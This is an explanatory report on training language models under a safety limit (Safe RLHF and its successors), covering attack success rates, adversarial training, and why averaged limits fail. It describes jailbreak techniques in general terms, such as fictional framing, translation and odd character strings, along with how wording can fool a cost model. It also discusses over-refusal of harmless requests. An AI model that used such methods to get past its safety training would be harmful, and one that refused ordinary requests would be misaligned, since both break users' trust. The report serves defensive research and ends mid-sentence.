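# Using automated attacks to harden language models trained under safety constraints

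## Background: safety training, jailbreaks and red-teaming

Constrained alignment trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping an estimated harm score below a set limit. Automated red-teaming uses a program or a second language model to search for prompts that still make the trained model give harmful answers. Developers can combine the two by using those prompts in further training, in the hope that the harm score will then stay below the limit on hostile prompts as well as ordinary ones. Knowing how developers make an assistant and how researchers count its safety failures helps in judging whether that hope is reasonable.

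### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting pre-trained or "base" model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which two models received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

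That further training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to sample prompts, token by token. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), set the pattern. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for the imitation step, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Developers have since added many more stages to what they call post-training, but they still use supervised fine-tuning and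 RLHF.

RLHF needs a number to maximise, and a comparison is not a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, does the conversion. It assumes that every answer to a prompt x has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

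Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one such score. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), averaged over the recorded comparisons, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model.

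The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. This is harmless when scores are only used to rank answers, but setting a limit on a score requires a fixed zero.

The scores are also fairly rough estimates. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in cross-validation the reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with about 70% accuracy.

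With a reward model in hand, training proceeds by trial. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Push this too far and the model drifts towards text that the reward model overrates, a failure known as over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and maximise

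E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the model in training, y is an answer it writes, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π comes to favour answers that the reference model would rarely give. The larger the coefficient β, the closer π stays to the reference model and the less it can change to increase reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the KL term in this form, before today's chatbots.

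Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It scores each answer as β times the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model, puts that score into the Bradley-Terry loss, and trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons. According to Lambert, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled tests, but developers use it widely because it is much simpler to run.

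### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Nothing described so far distinguishes a good answer from a safe one, and most requests don't require the distinction. But suppose a user asks for help building a website that imitates a bank's login page and collects the passwords people type into it. One possible answer is vague and half wrong, while another is complete, correct and ready to run. A rater who judges by helpfulness will pick the second, just as they would if the user had asked about a tax form, even though the qualities that make it more helpful also make it more harmful.

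During training, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness to the user first, because the alternative required design decisions that they left to future work. In the final evaluations they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The training signal therefore conflicted with the evaluation criteria on requests where safety was at stake. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) explain in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, that if labellers have an incentive to give high marks to whatever seems more helpful, a detailed harmful answer can earn a high reward, so a model that produces one is doing what it was trained to do.

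Asking raters to weigh both qualities in a single preference is an improvement, but the reward model must still infer an unstated trade-off between help and harm. It can also lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of red-teaming, calls this "overkill" and gives the example of a user who wants to know how to "kill" a Python process. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless. Constrained methods such as Safe RLHF address these problems by scoring helpfulness and harm separately and capping the harm score.

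### Jailbreaks and attack success rates

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an aligned model give a response that its training aimed to prevent. The underlying request may be ordinary, such as the one for a phishing site above. The jailbreak changes how that request is presented, for example by setting it in a fictional scenario, translating it, adding a string of odd characters, or putting a long stretch of other material before it.

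Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weak points before someone else does. People can do it by hand, and the early jailbreaks came largely from trial and error, but hand-written attacks are slow to produce. Automated red-teaming uses a program to generate the attacks. Lin and colleagues describe all such programs as searches, with a space of possible prompts, a goal that scores each candidate, and an operation that turns the current candidates into new ones. The operation might use the model's gradients to guide swaps of single tokens, or use a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal.

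The attacker is the model or search procedure that writes the adversarial prompts, and the defender is the model under attack, or the one that developers are trying to harden. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that adds a judge. The attacker turns a harmful goal into a prompt, the defender (called the victim in the paper) answers, and the judge, usually another language model, marks the answer 1 for harmful or 0 for not.

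The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the attack obtains a harmful response. The name is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate counts goals met, not attacks that work. If an attacker tries fifty prompts for one goal and only one gets through, the goal counts the same as if all fifty had.

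This makes the number of attempts decisive. Suppose each attempt on a certain request has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^K

which is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, and about 63% for a hundred. The same defender, facing an attack of unchanged quality, looks nearly perfect or mostly broken depending on how long the tester kept going. Run the sum backwards and it gives a sense of how much hardening has to achieve: to hold the risk over a hundred attempts below 10%, the chance per attempt must fall to about 0.1%.

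In real tests, requests differ in difficulty, so no single probability describes a whole test set. If half the requests were unbreakable and the other half had a 2% chance of being broken on each attempt, the average would still be 1% per attempt, but a hundred attempts would break only about 43% of all requests. Attempts also may not be independent, and an attacker that learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts allowed. When Feng and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a method based on random changes to the prompt did worse than a rival on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

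The effect is large in practice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, on 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. In the main test, which took one answer per request, a language-model judge counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, the success rate under the same judge was 50%. Some of that increase may be judge error, since picking the worst-looking of 100 answers also selects for the judge's mistakes, and some answers were incoherent. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

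Differences in the number of attempts also distort comparisons between published attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for a rival. The first method got 392 sampled responses per goal, and the second got one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the gap alone is not evidence that the first method is better.

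The judge matters about as much as the budget, and a success rate is nearly impossible to interpret unless both are reported. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that translates requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% under a judge that checks only for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% under one that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. Many of the "successes" they inspected were the request itself, translated back into English.

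### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. The idea comes from image classification. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would see no difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to compute such changes and mixed the altered pictures, with their correct labels, into the training data. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the aim as a single problem:

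min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, label) ]

The inner step of the formula is the attack. For a picture x with its correct label, it finds the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, chosen from a set S of allowed changes (for instance, every change that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount). The outer step adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered picture, and the process repeats over the whole training set. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs, while this method minimises the average loss on the worst allowed version of each input, so the network does well only if no allowed change defeats it.

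In practice, researchers approximate the inner maximum rather than compute it exactly. Madry and colleagues did this by taking repeated gradient steps that increase the loss. The network therefore learns to resist the attacks found during training, and testers have to check whether it resists others.

This idea is harder to apply to language models. Text consists of discrete tokens rather than smoothly varying pixels, so gradient steps don't lead directly to a usable prompt. The set S is also harder to define, because a jailbreak may rewrite an entire request and no small distance threshold separates the allowed rewordings from the rest. There is no correct label to compare with, only an estimate of harm from a judge or a cost model (the harm-scoring counterpart of a reward model). Finally, a language model can easily lower its loss on hostile prompts by refusing anything that looks remotely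 like one, which an image classifier can't do.

Adversarial training is still worth trying because ordinary safety training seems to cover too narrow a range of data, and Ji and colleagues class adversarial training among the methods that widen that range. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), reviewing 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences, observe that recent models often resist plainly harmful requests better than earlier ones did, but that this does not make them robust to prompts built to get past their training. Constrained alignment normally enforces its safety limit on average, over prompts that nobody optimised to break it. The question is whether developers can use attacks to make that limit hold on prompts designed to break it.

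## How constrained alignment enforces a safety limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the form of constrained alignment that later methods build on. It adds a second learned score, for harm, to the usual RLHF pipeline and requires the average of that score to stay below a limit. Most later methods keep the same limit but are designed to find the right weight for harm with less computation or more stably.

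### Separate labels for help and harm

The labellers for Safe RLHF first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm that includes financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk under any of the 14. They then compared answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the request is for a fake bank login page, the complete, working answer ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness. Labellers don't have to decide how much help makes up for how much harm, because a later stage of training handles that trade-off.

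Splitting the question made the labels somewhat more consistent. Labellers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The separate labels are still noisy, which makes both learned scores noisy too.

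### A cost model with a fixed zero

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The harm comparisons could train a second model in the same way, but its scores would have no fixed zero point from which to set a limit.

Dai and colleagues fix the zero with the safe and unsafe marks. For each pair of answers, the cost model minimises

−log σ( c(x, worse) − c(x, better) ) − log σ( s_worse · c(x, worse) ) − log σ( s_better · c(x, better) )

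Here "worse" is the answer the labellers ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an answer they marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term is the usual comparison loss, and the other two are classification terms that depend on the sign of each score. For an unsafe answer, the classification term is about 0.13 if the cost is +2 and about 2.13 if it is −2, so training pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it.

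The justification for this addition relies on an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Nobody has to write this answer. Each classification term is a Bradley-Terry comparison with it, in which an unsafe answer should come out as more harmful and a safe one as less harmful.

The extra terms are essential. When Dai and colleagues trained a harm model on the first round's comparisons alone, it predicted 69.5% of the preferences but only 55.4% of the safety marks, and the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. With the classification terms, accuracy rose to 74.47% on preferences and 95.62% on safety marks. In the second and third rounds, when the answers came from models already trained for safety, accuracy on the safety marks fell to about 85%. The training algorithm applies the limit only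 to the cost model's estimate of harm, so a model can meet the limit exactly and still give harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

### From every answer to the average answer

Once the cost has a zero, the obvious safety rule is that no answer may score above it, and Dai and colleagues write this version down first. The model should maximise expected reward subject to

c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x drawn from D and every answer y drawn from π(·|x)

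where D is the distribution of training prompts. A model that satisfied this rule would never give an answer with a positive cost to any prompt that D can produce.

They then relax the rule that every possible answer must be safe, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee it. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, relax it in their own method for much the same reason, saying that the strict problem is hard to solve with neural networks. Training only covers the answers that the model happens to write, but a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so some harmful answer nearly always remains possible. A strict rule would also need a separate penalty weight for each combination of prompt and answer, and there are far too many to list.

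The replacement is a single rule about the average:

E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ

The average is taken over prompts from D and the model's answers to them. Dai and colleagues set τ to 0 in their first round of training and to −3 in the second and third. Lowering τ tends to reduce the probability of harmful answers but doesn't fix it, although they describe the setting as a way to control that probability. For example, the average is still −3 if one answer in ten has a cost of +6 and the other nine have a cost of −4. Good behaviour on common prompts can also offset bad behaviour on rare ones. Stricter limits are possible, but Safe RLHF and the main methods derived from it use the average.

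### Raising and lowering the price of harm

To train under the limit, Dai and colleagues turn it into a price with a Lagrangian, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints. Written with the KL penalty from ordinary RLHF, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − λ · ( E[ c(x, y) ] − τ )

The multiplier λ can be zero or positive. Training looks for the model π that makes L as large as possible when λ is chosen to make L as small as possible. If the average cost is above τ, the last bracket is positive and L can fall without bound as λ grows. If the average cost is below τ, the bracket is negative and L is lowest at λ = 0, where there is no penalty. A model can therefore keep L from falling without bound only by staying within the limit.

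In practice, the algorithm alternates small steps. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the model to increase

( r − λ · c ) / ( 1 + λ )

minus the usual KL penalty with weight β. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the training signal under control when λ becomes large. It also has a side effect. Multiply the whole expression by 1 + λ, and the KL weight becomes (1 + λ)β, so a high price on harm also ties the model more closely to the reference model than the plain Lagrangian would.

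After the model's step, the algorithm updates the multiplier with

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · ( average cost − τ )

where α is a small step size (0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards) and a moving average of recent cost scores stands in for the true average. While the limit is broken, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next step. When there is slack, λ falls and training can go back to helpfulness. The logarithm keeps λ positive throughout.

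A developer could instead choose a fixed weight ν and maximise r − ν · c for the whole run, which Dai and colleagues call reward shaping. They tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights (1 and 2) still did worse than Safe RLHF.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues tested the whole method on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter assistant from 2023. About half of its answers to their prompts were harmful. They ran three rounds of labelling, score-model training and reinforcement learning, which produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. From the second round on, they added prompts that their own researchers had used to break the previous model.

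On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In pairwise comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the conventional Elo scale, those gaps correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% for Beaver-v3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gaps were 245 and 268 points.

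It is hard to tell how much of this came from the constraint itself, because each round also introduced new labels, new score models and a new mix of prompts. Comparisons within the first round are easier to interpret. Dai and colleagues collected single overall preferences on the same first-round answers and ran conventional RLHF on them. Helpfulness improved noticeably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Replacing the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier also gave a much smaller gain in harmlessness. These results support using separate labels and the combined cost model, at least for one small model.

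Beaver-v3's Elo gain for helpfulness is weak evidence about how it handles ordinary requests. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) points out that Dai and colleagues judged helpfulness and harmlessness on the same red-teaming prompts. On such prompts, a judge tends to rate safe answers as helpful too. In their own early experiments, Wachi and colleagues found that the judge rated Beaver-v2 and a model trained only for safety as more helpful than people did. They also report that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers.

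The method also has practical problems. The labels cost about $70,000 and the training equipment about $120,000. The method covers only single-turn conversations. Training the model and the multiplier λ together can be unstable, because each adjusts to the other while the other is still changing. The model may refuse too often while λ is high, after which λ falls and harmful answers return. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that such alternating methods are not guaranteed to converge, even though the underlying problem is mathematically well behaved.

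### Solving for the multiplier in advance

Huang and colleagues get around the alternation by working out the right λ before they train anything. This is possible because, for any fixed λ, the model that maximises the Lagrangian has a known formula:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( ( r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y) ) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula starts from the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with reward and shrinks with cost, and divides by Z(x) so the probabilities add up to 1. When λ = 0, the formula gives the best model for ordinary RLHF.

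Suppose that, for a single harmful prompt with β = 1, the reference model answers fully half the time and refuses half the time. The full answer has r = 2 and c = +1, the refusal has r = 0 and c = −1, and the limit is τ = −0.5.

Without a limit, the full answer's odds against the refusal are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so its probability p is about 0.88. The average cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or about 0.76, which is far above the limit of −0.5. Meeting the limit requires p ≤ 0.25, or odds of at most 1 to 3. According to the formula, a multiplier λ changes the odds to e^(2 − 2λ), because the two answers differ by 2 in reward and by 2 in cost. Setting e^(2 − 2λ) = 1/3 gives λ = 1 + (ln 3)/2, or about 1.55. The constrained model then gives the full answer a quarter of the time and refuses the rest of the time.

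Alternating updates to the model and the multiplier λ can reach the same number by trial. At the starting value of λ = 1, the two answers are equally likely and the average cost is 0, which breaks the limit. If we apply Dai and colleagues' update rule with a large step size of 0.5 and let the model adapt fully to each new value of λ, the multiplier rises from 1 to 1.28, 1.48 and 1.54, while the probability of the full answer drops from 0.50 to 0.36, 0.28 and 0.25. Adapting a real language model to each new value takes a stretch of reinforcement learning.

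Huang and colleagues avoid that by substituting π_λ back into the Lagrangian. The result is the dual function, which depends on λ alone:

D(λ) = λτ + β · E_x[ ln E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( ( r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y) ) / β ) ] ]

This function is convex, so gradient descent can minimise it over λ ≥ 0. Its slope at any λ is τ minus the average cost of π_λ. If the minimum is at a positive λ, the slope there is zero and the model meets the limit exactly. If the minimum is at λ = 0, the model meets the limit without any penalty on cost.

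They can then rely on strong duality, which means that the lowest value of D equals the best value of the original objective that any model within the limit can reach. In the example, D is 1.43 at λ = 0, falls to 0.37 at λ = 1.55, and rises to 0.43 at λ = 2. The constrained model has an average reward of 0.50 and a KL penalty of 0.13, so its objective value is also 0.37. The limit therefore lowers the best achievable value of the original objective from 1.43 to 0.37.

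The main condition for strong duality here is that some policy satisfies the limit with some margin. This is usually easy to meet, since a model that refuses everything risky would normally qualify. However, the result covers all possible probability distributions over answers, and a real network can only approximate the best one.

Duality also casts some doubt on Dai and colleagues' comparison of a changing λ with seven fixed weights. If the theory applies, one fixed weight reproduces the constrained solution, so a changing λ shouldn't beat every fixed one. Their seven weights may have missed the right value, as they tried nothing between 2 and 5. Varying λ may also help PPO during training, or the extra KL weight in their version may matter. In any case, the main advantage of the multiplier seems to be that developers can choose a limit and let an algorithm find the weight.

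### Prediction against measurement

The inner average in D(λ) runs over answers from the existing reference model, so Huang and colleagues can sample and score those answers once, then reuse the scores for any λ, β or limit. They used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each. The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimate of λ settled with about 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt it was too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because a small sample can miss the rare answers that are both safe and useful, which makes the limit look harder to satisfy than it is.

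The algorithm then takes pairs of answers, labels one answer in each pair as preferred according to r − λ · c, and trains the language model on these artificial preferences with DPO in a single run. Huang and colleagues call this version MoCAN. They tested it with the starting model and the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF.

They express the limit as a margin, which is how far the trained model's average cost must fall below the reference model's. In the worked example, the reference model has an average cost of 0, so τ = −0.5 is a margin of 0.5. Any constant added to all the cost scores cancels out, so this form doesn't need the fixed zero that Dai and colleagues built into their cost model. But a margin only guarantees an improvement over the reference model, so the trained model's safety also depends on how harmful the reference model was.

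Huang and colleagues trained a model at each of eight values of λ and compared the predicted margin with the measured one, giving a 95% confidence interval for the measurement.

| λ | Predicted margin | Measured margin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
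| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions are good. Six of the eight fall within the interval (the last one right at its edge), and in the other two cases the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. In the top row, where the penalty on harm was only 0.10, the trained model was more harmful than the model it started from, because the reward model scores some harmful responses as helpful.

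The table confirms that the optimisation works as intended, but not that the models became safer by the predicted amounts, because the same cost model supplied both the training signal and the measurement. The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, and none came from an attack on the newly trained models. However, Huang and colleagues ran a separate comparison with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the MoCAN models were the safest at any given level of helpfulness among the methods they tried, including Beaver-v1.

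The savings in computation look large. Huang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on one 48 GB graphics card to align each model, while Dai and colleagues needed 10 to 20 hours per round on a server with eight 80 GB cards. Some of that difference must come from Huang and colleagues' use of LoRA, which is independent of the dual method. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network.

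Du and colleagues also prove that errors in the score models have a limited effect. If the cost model's error is ε, the trained model misses the required margin by at most an amount proportional to ε. This bound assumes that the ideal constrained model would also satisfy the limit according to the imperfect cost model, which they call hard to verify. Because ε is the average error on answers that the reference model writes to prompts from D, a cost model could be badly wrong about a rare type of prompt and still have a small ε.

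### Variants built on preference optimisation

Several other methods apply the same average limit but use DPO or something similar instead of PPO. Liu, Sun and Zheng's constrained DPO (2024) is the closest to the alternating scheme. As Du and colleagues describe it, the method uses a reward model and a cost model to relabel pairs of answers according to r − λ · c, then trains on the relabeled pairs with DPO. It repeats this with an updated λ each time, so a full run trains the language model several times. Huang and colleagues add that the update rule can let λ fall below zero, in which case the method would reward harm and might not solve the original problem.

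Wachi and colleagues' method, SACPO, relies on a convenient property of the exponential in the formula for π_λ. Since exp(a − b) = exp(a) · exp(−b), the factor splits into one part for reward and one for cost:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x) · exp( −λ · c(x, y) / β )

where π_r is the best model for reward alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness, take the result as the new reference model, and train again for safety with a KL weight of β/λ. In the worked example, the first step raises the full answer to 0.88 and the second brings it down to 0.25, just as if both had happened together. Neither step needs an explicit reward or cost model. The second step can also start from any model that someone else has already trained for helpfulness.

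In theory, the order of the two steps makes no difference. In Wachi and colleagues' experiments, both orders generally gave comparable models, although one setting produced a clear gap, which they could not fully explain. The choice of algorithm had a larger effect. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from comparisons, worked well for the helpfulness step and badly for the safety step. Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 red-teaming prompts to avoid the problem with Dai and colleagues' evaluation. As judged by GPT-4, the better SACPO models beat the Safe RLHF models on both qualities, with no more training data than Beaver-v1 had.

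However, SACPO doesn't determine λ, so Wachi and colleagues train models at a range of values of β/λ and compare the results. Their shortcut, P-SACPO, trains one deliberately over-cautious model and averages its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model, in a proportion the developer can adjust. This works well in their tests, but the averaging has no theoretical guarantee.

Du and colleagues restore the search for λ, which SACPO takes as given. This is the main difference between SACPO and their method, primal-dual DPO. Their method first trains one model for helpfulness with standard DPO, then trains a second model on the harm comparisons over several rounds, each with its own value of λ. They derive the second model's loss differently from Wachi and colleagues, but once the terms in π_ref cancel, it is the same as the loss for SACPO's safety step with DPO. In their experiments,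 primal-dual DPO did better than SACPO and about as well as P-SACPO.

| Method | What it trains | How it sets λ | Guarantee for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | Reward model, cost model, language model with PPO | Adjusts it throughout training | None |
| Constrained DPO (Liu, Sun and Zheng) | Reward model, cost model, language model with repeated DPO | Adjusts it between runs | None |
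| MoCAN (Huang and colleagues) | Language model once, given a reward model and a cost model | Computes it beforehand from sampled answers | Shortfall proportional to score-model error |
| SACPO (Wachi and colleagues) | Language model for helpfulness, then again for safety | Leaves it to the developer | Bounds that worsen if λ is wrong |
| Primal-dual DPO (Du and colleagues) | Helpfulness model once, then safety model in rounds | Adjusts it between rounds | Bounds that depend on what the preference data cover |

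Optimistic primal-dual training, which appeared in February 2026, is designed to reduce the instability of alternating updates. The primal and dual updates each follow a forecast of their next gradient, typically twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which reduces overshooting. Moskovitz and colleagues had used optimistic steps for constrained reinforcement learning in 2023, aiming to make the final policy approach the solution. Weaker results apply only to the average of all the policies produced during training. The difference matters for language models because developers release the last model, not an average of the run.

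The bounds in the table give only loose safety margins. Wachi and colleagues' bound on how far a model can exceed the limit contains the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines the uncertainty in the reward and cost estimates with the error in λ. At β = 0.1, a common setting, a Γ of 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 7, and a Γ of 0.3 multiplies it by about 400. Du and colleagues' bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the possible prompts and answers. That dependence disappears only in a version of the method that collects new comparisons during training and deliberately explores answers the data don't cover. Even then, the bound applies to the average cost over the training prompts, so it does not limit the cost of any single prompt.

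## Why a model can meet its limit and still be broken

A model can satisfy the limit E[c] ≤ τ and still answer a jailbreak in full. The average covers the training prompts, not the reworded ones that attackers send later. Very safe answers can also offset harmful ones in the average. In addition, the costs c come from a learned model that can misjudge unfamiliar text. Researchers have proposed several stricter limits, but most address the averaging, not the choice of prompts.

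### How an attack shifts the odds

The formula for the constrained model π_λ shows what an attack would do to a perfectly trained model. Take a harmful answer h and a refusal s to the same prompt x, and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. The normalising term Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π_λ(h|x) / π_λ(s|x) = [ π_ref(h|x) / π_ref(s|x) ] · exp( (Δr − λ · Δc) / β )

where Δr and Δc are the reward and cost of the harmful answer minus those of the refusal. The constrained model's odds of giving the harmful answer are the reference model's odds times a factor that depends only on the scores, λ and β.

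Suppose an attacker rewords the prompt x so that the reference model's odds of giving the harmful answer become k times as high, while the reward and cost of each answer stay the same. The factor by which constrained training scales those odds doesn't change, so the constrained model's odds also become k times as high. Constrained training lowers the odds of harm without making them less sensitive to wording.

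In the previous section's example, the reference odds were 1:1 and the factor was 1/3, so the constrained model gave the full answer 25% of the time. Its expected cost was −0.5, exactly at the limit. If a jailbreak raises the reference odds to 19:1, the constrained odds rise from 1:3 to 19:3. The model then gives the full answer 86% of the time, and its expected cost on that prompt is +0.73. But if 1% of prompts contain the jailbreak, the average cost over all prompts rises only from −0.5 to −0.488. That shift is about one standard error in a sample of 5,000 answers, so a developer watching the average could easily miss it.

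Adding the jailbreak to the training prompts at the same 1% rate hardly helps. λ only has to rise from 1.55 to 1.57 to bring the average back to −0.5, which lowers the chance of a full answer to the jailbreak from 86.4% to 86.0%. Holding the jailbreak itself to the limit would take a λ of 3.02, at which the model would fully answer the ordinary version of the request less than 2% of the time. Nothing is lost when the request is plainly harmful, but the same λ applies to every prompt, including borderline ones where a useful answer has a slightly positive cost.

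These figures describe the ideal solution. A real network need not follow the formula on prompts outside its training data, because the training objective has no term for them. The attack will gain less than a factor of k if the network has learnt to refuse the underlying request however a user phrases it, and may gain more if the network has only learnt to refuse certain wordings.

The formula applies more directly to methods that leave the reference model unchanged and choose among its answers when a prompt arrives. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate λ on a small set of calibration prompts and then score candidate answers by r − λ · c. They warn that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between the calibration prompts and those the system receives in use.

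### Safe answers can pay for harmful ones

Even on the training prompts, a limit of 0 on the average cost lets a very safe answer offset a harmful one. For example, a harmful answer with a cost of +1 and a very safe one with a cost of −3 average −1, which meets the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Averaging also weakens the training signal, because λ falls once the average cost is below τ, no matter how many individual answers are still harmful.

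Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training with a penalty on each unsafe answer did. A released Safe RLHF model had the same problem to a lesser degree: its average cost on their test prompts was −12.50, but 9.4% of its answers had a positive cost.

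### The cost model errs on unfamiliar text

Wachi and colleagues derive exactly how errors in the scores change the ideal model. Before normalisation, an error in the estimate of r − λ · c multiplies an answer's probability by exp(error/β). If the cost model underrates the full answer's cost by 0.5 on one type of prompt in the worked example, the probability of that answer rises from 25% to 42%. With β = 0.1 and λ solved again for the same limit, the same error raises it to over 98%.

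An attack can cause such errors if its wording, or the style of the resulting answer, is unlike the cost model's training data. If the cost model scores the full answer −1 instead of +1, the penalty no longer separates that answer from a refusal. The language model then gives the full answer 88% of the time, even if the reference odds stay at 1:1. The measured cost on those prompts would be −1, the best possible score in the example.

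It is harder to tell how often real cost models make such mistakes. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the cost model classified 90.6% of Safe RLHF's answers and 80.7% of SACPO's as safe. GPT-4 classified 51.2% and 59.5% as safe, which reverses their order. But GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, and harder prompts may explain much of the drop. Safe RLHF also trains against a cost model while SACPO doesn't need one, so scoring both with a cost model may favour Safe RLHF.

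### A penalty on each harmful answer

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, removes the credit for very safe answers. It maximises

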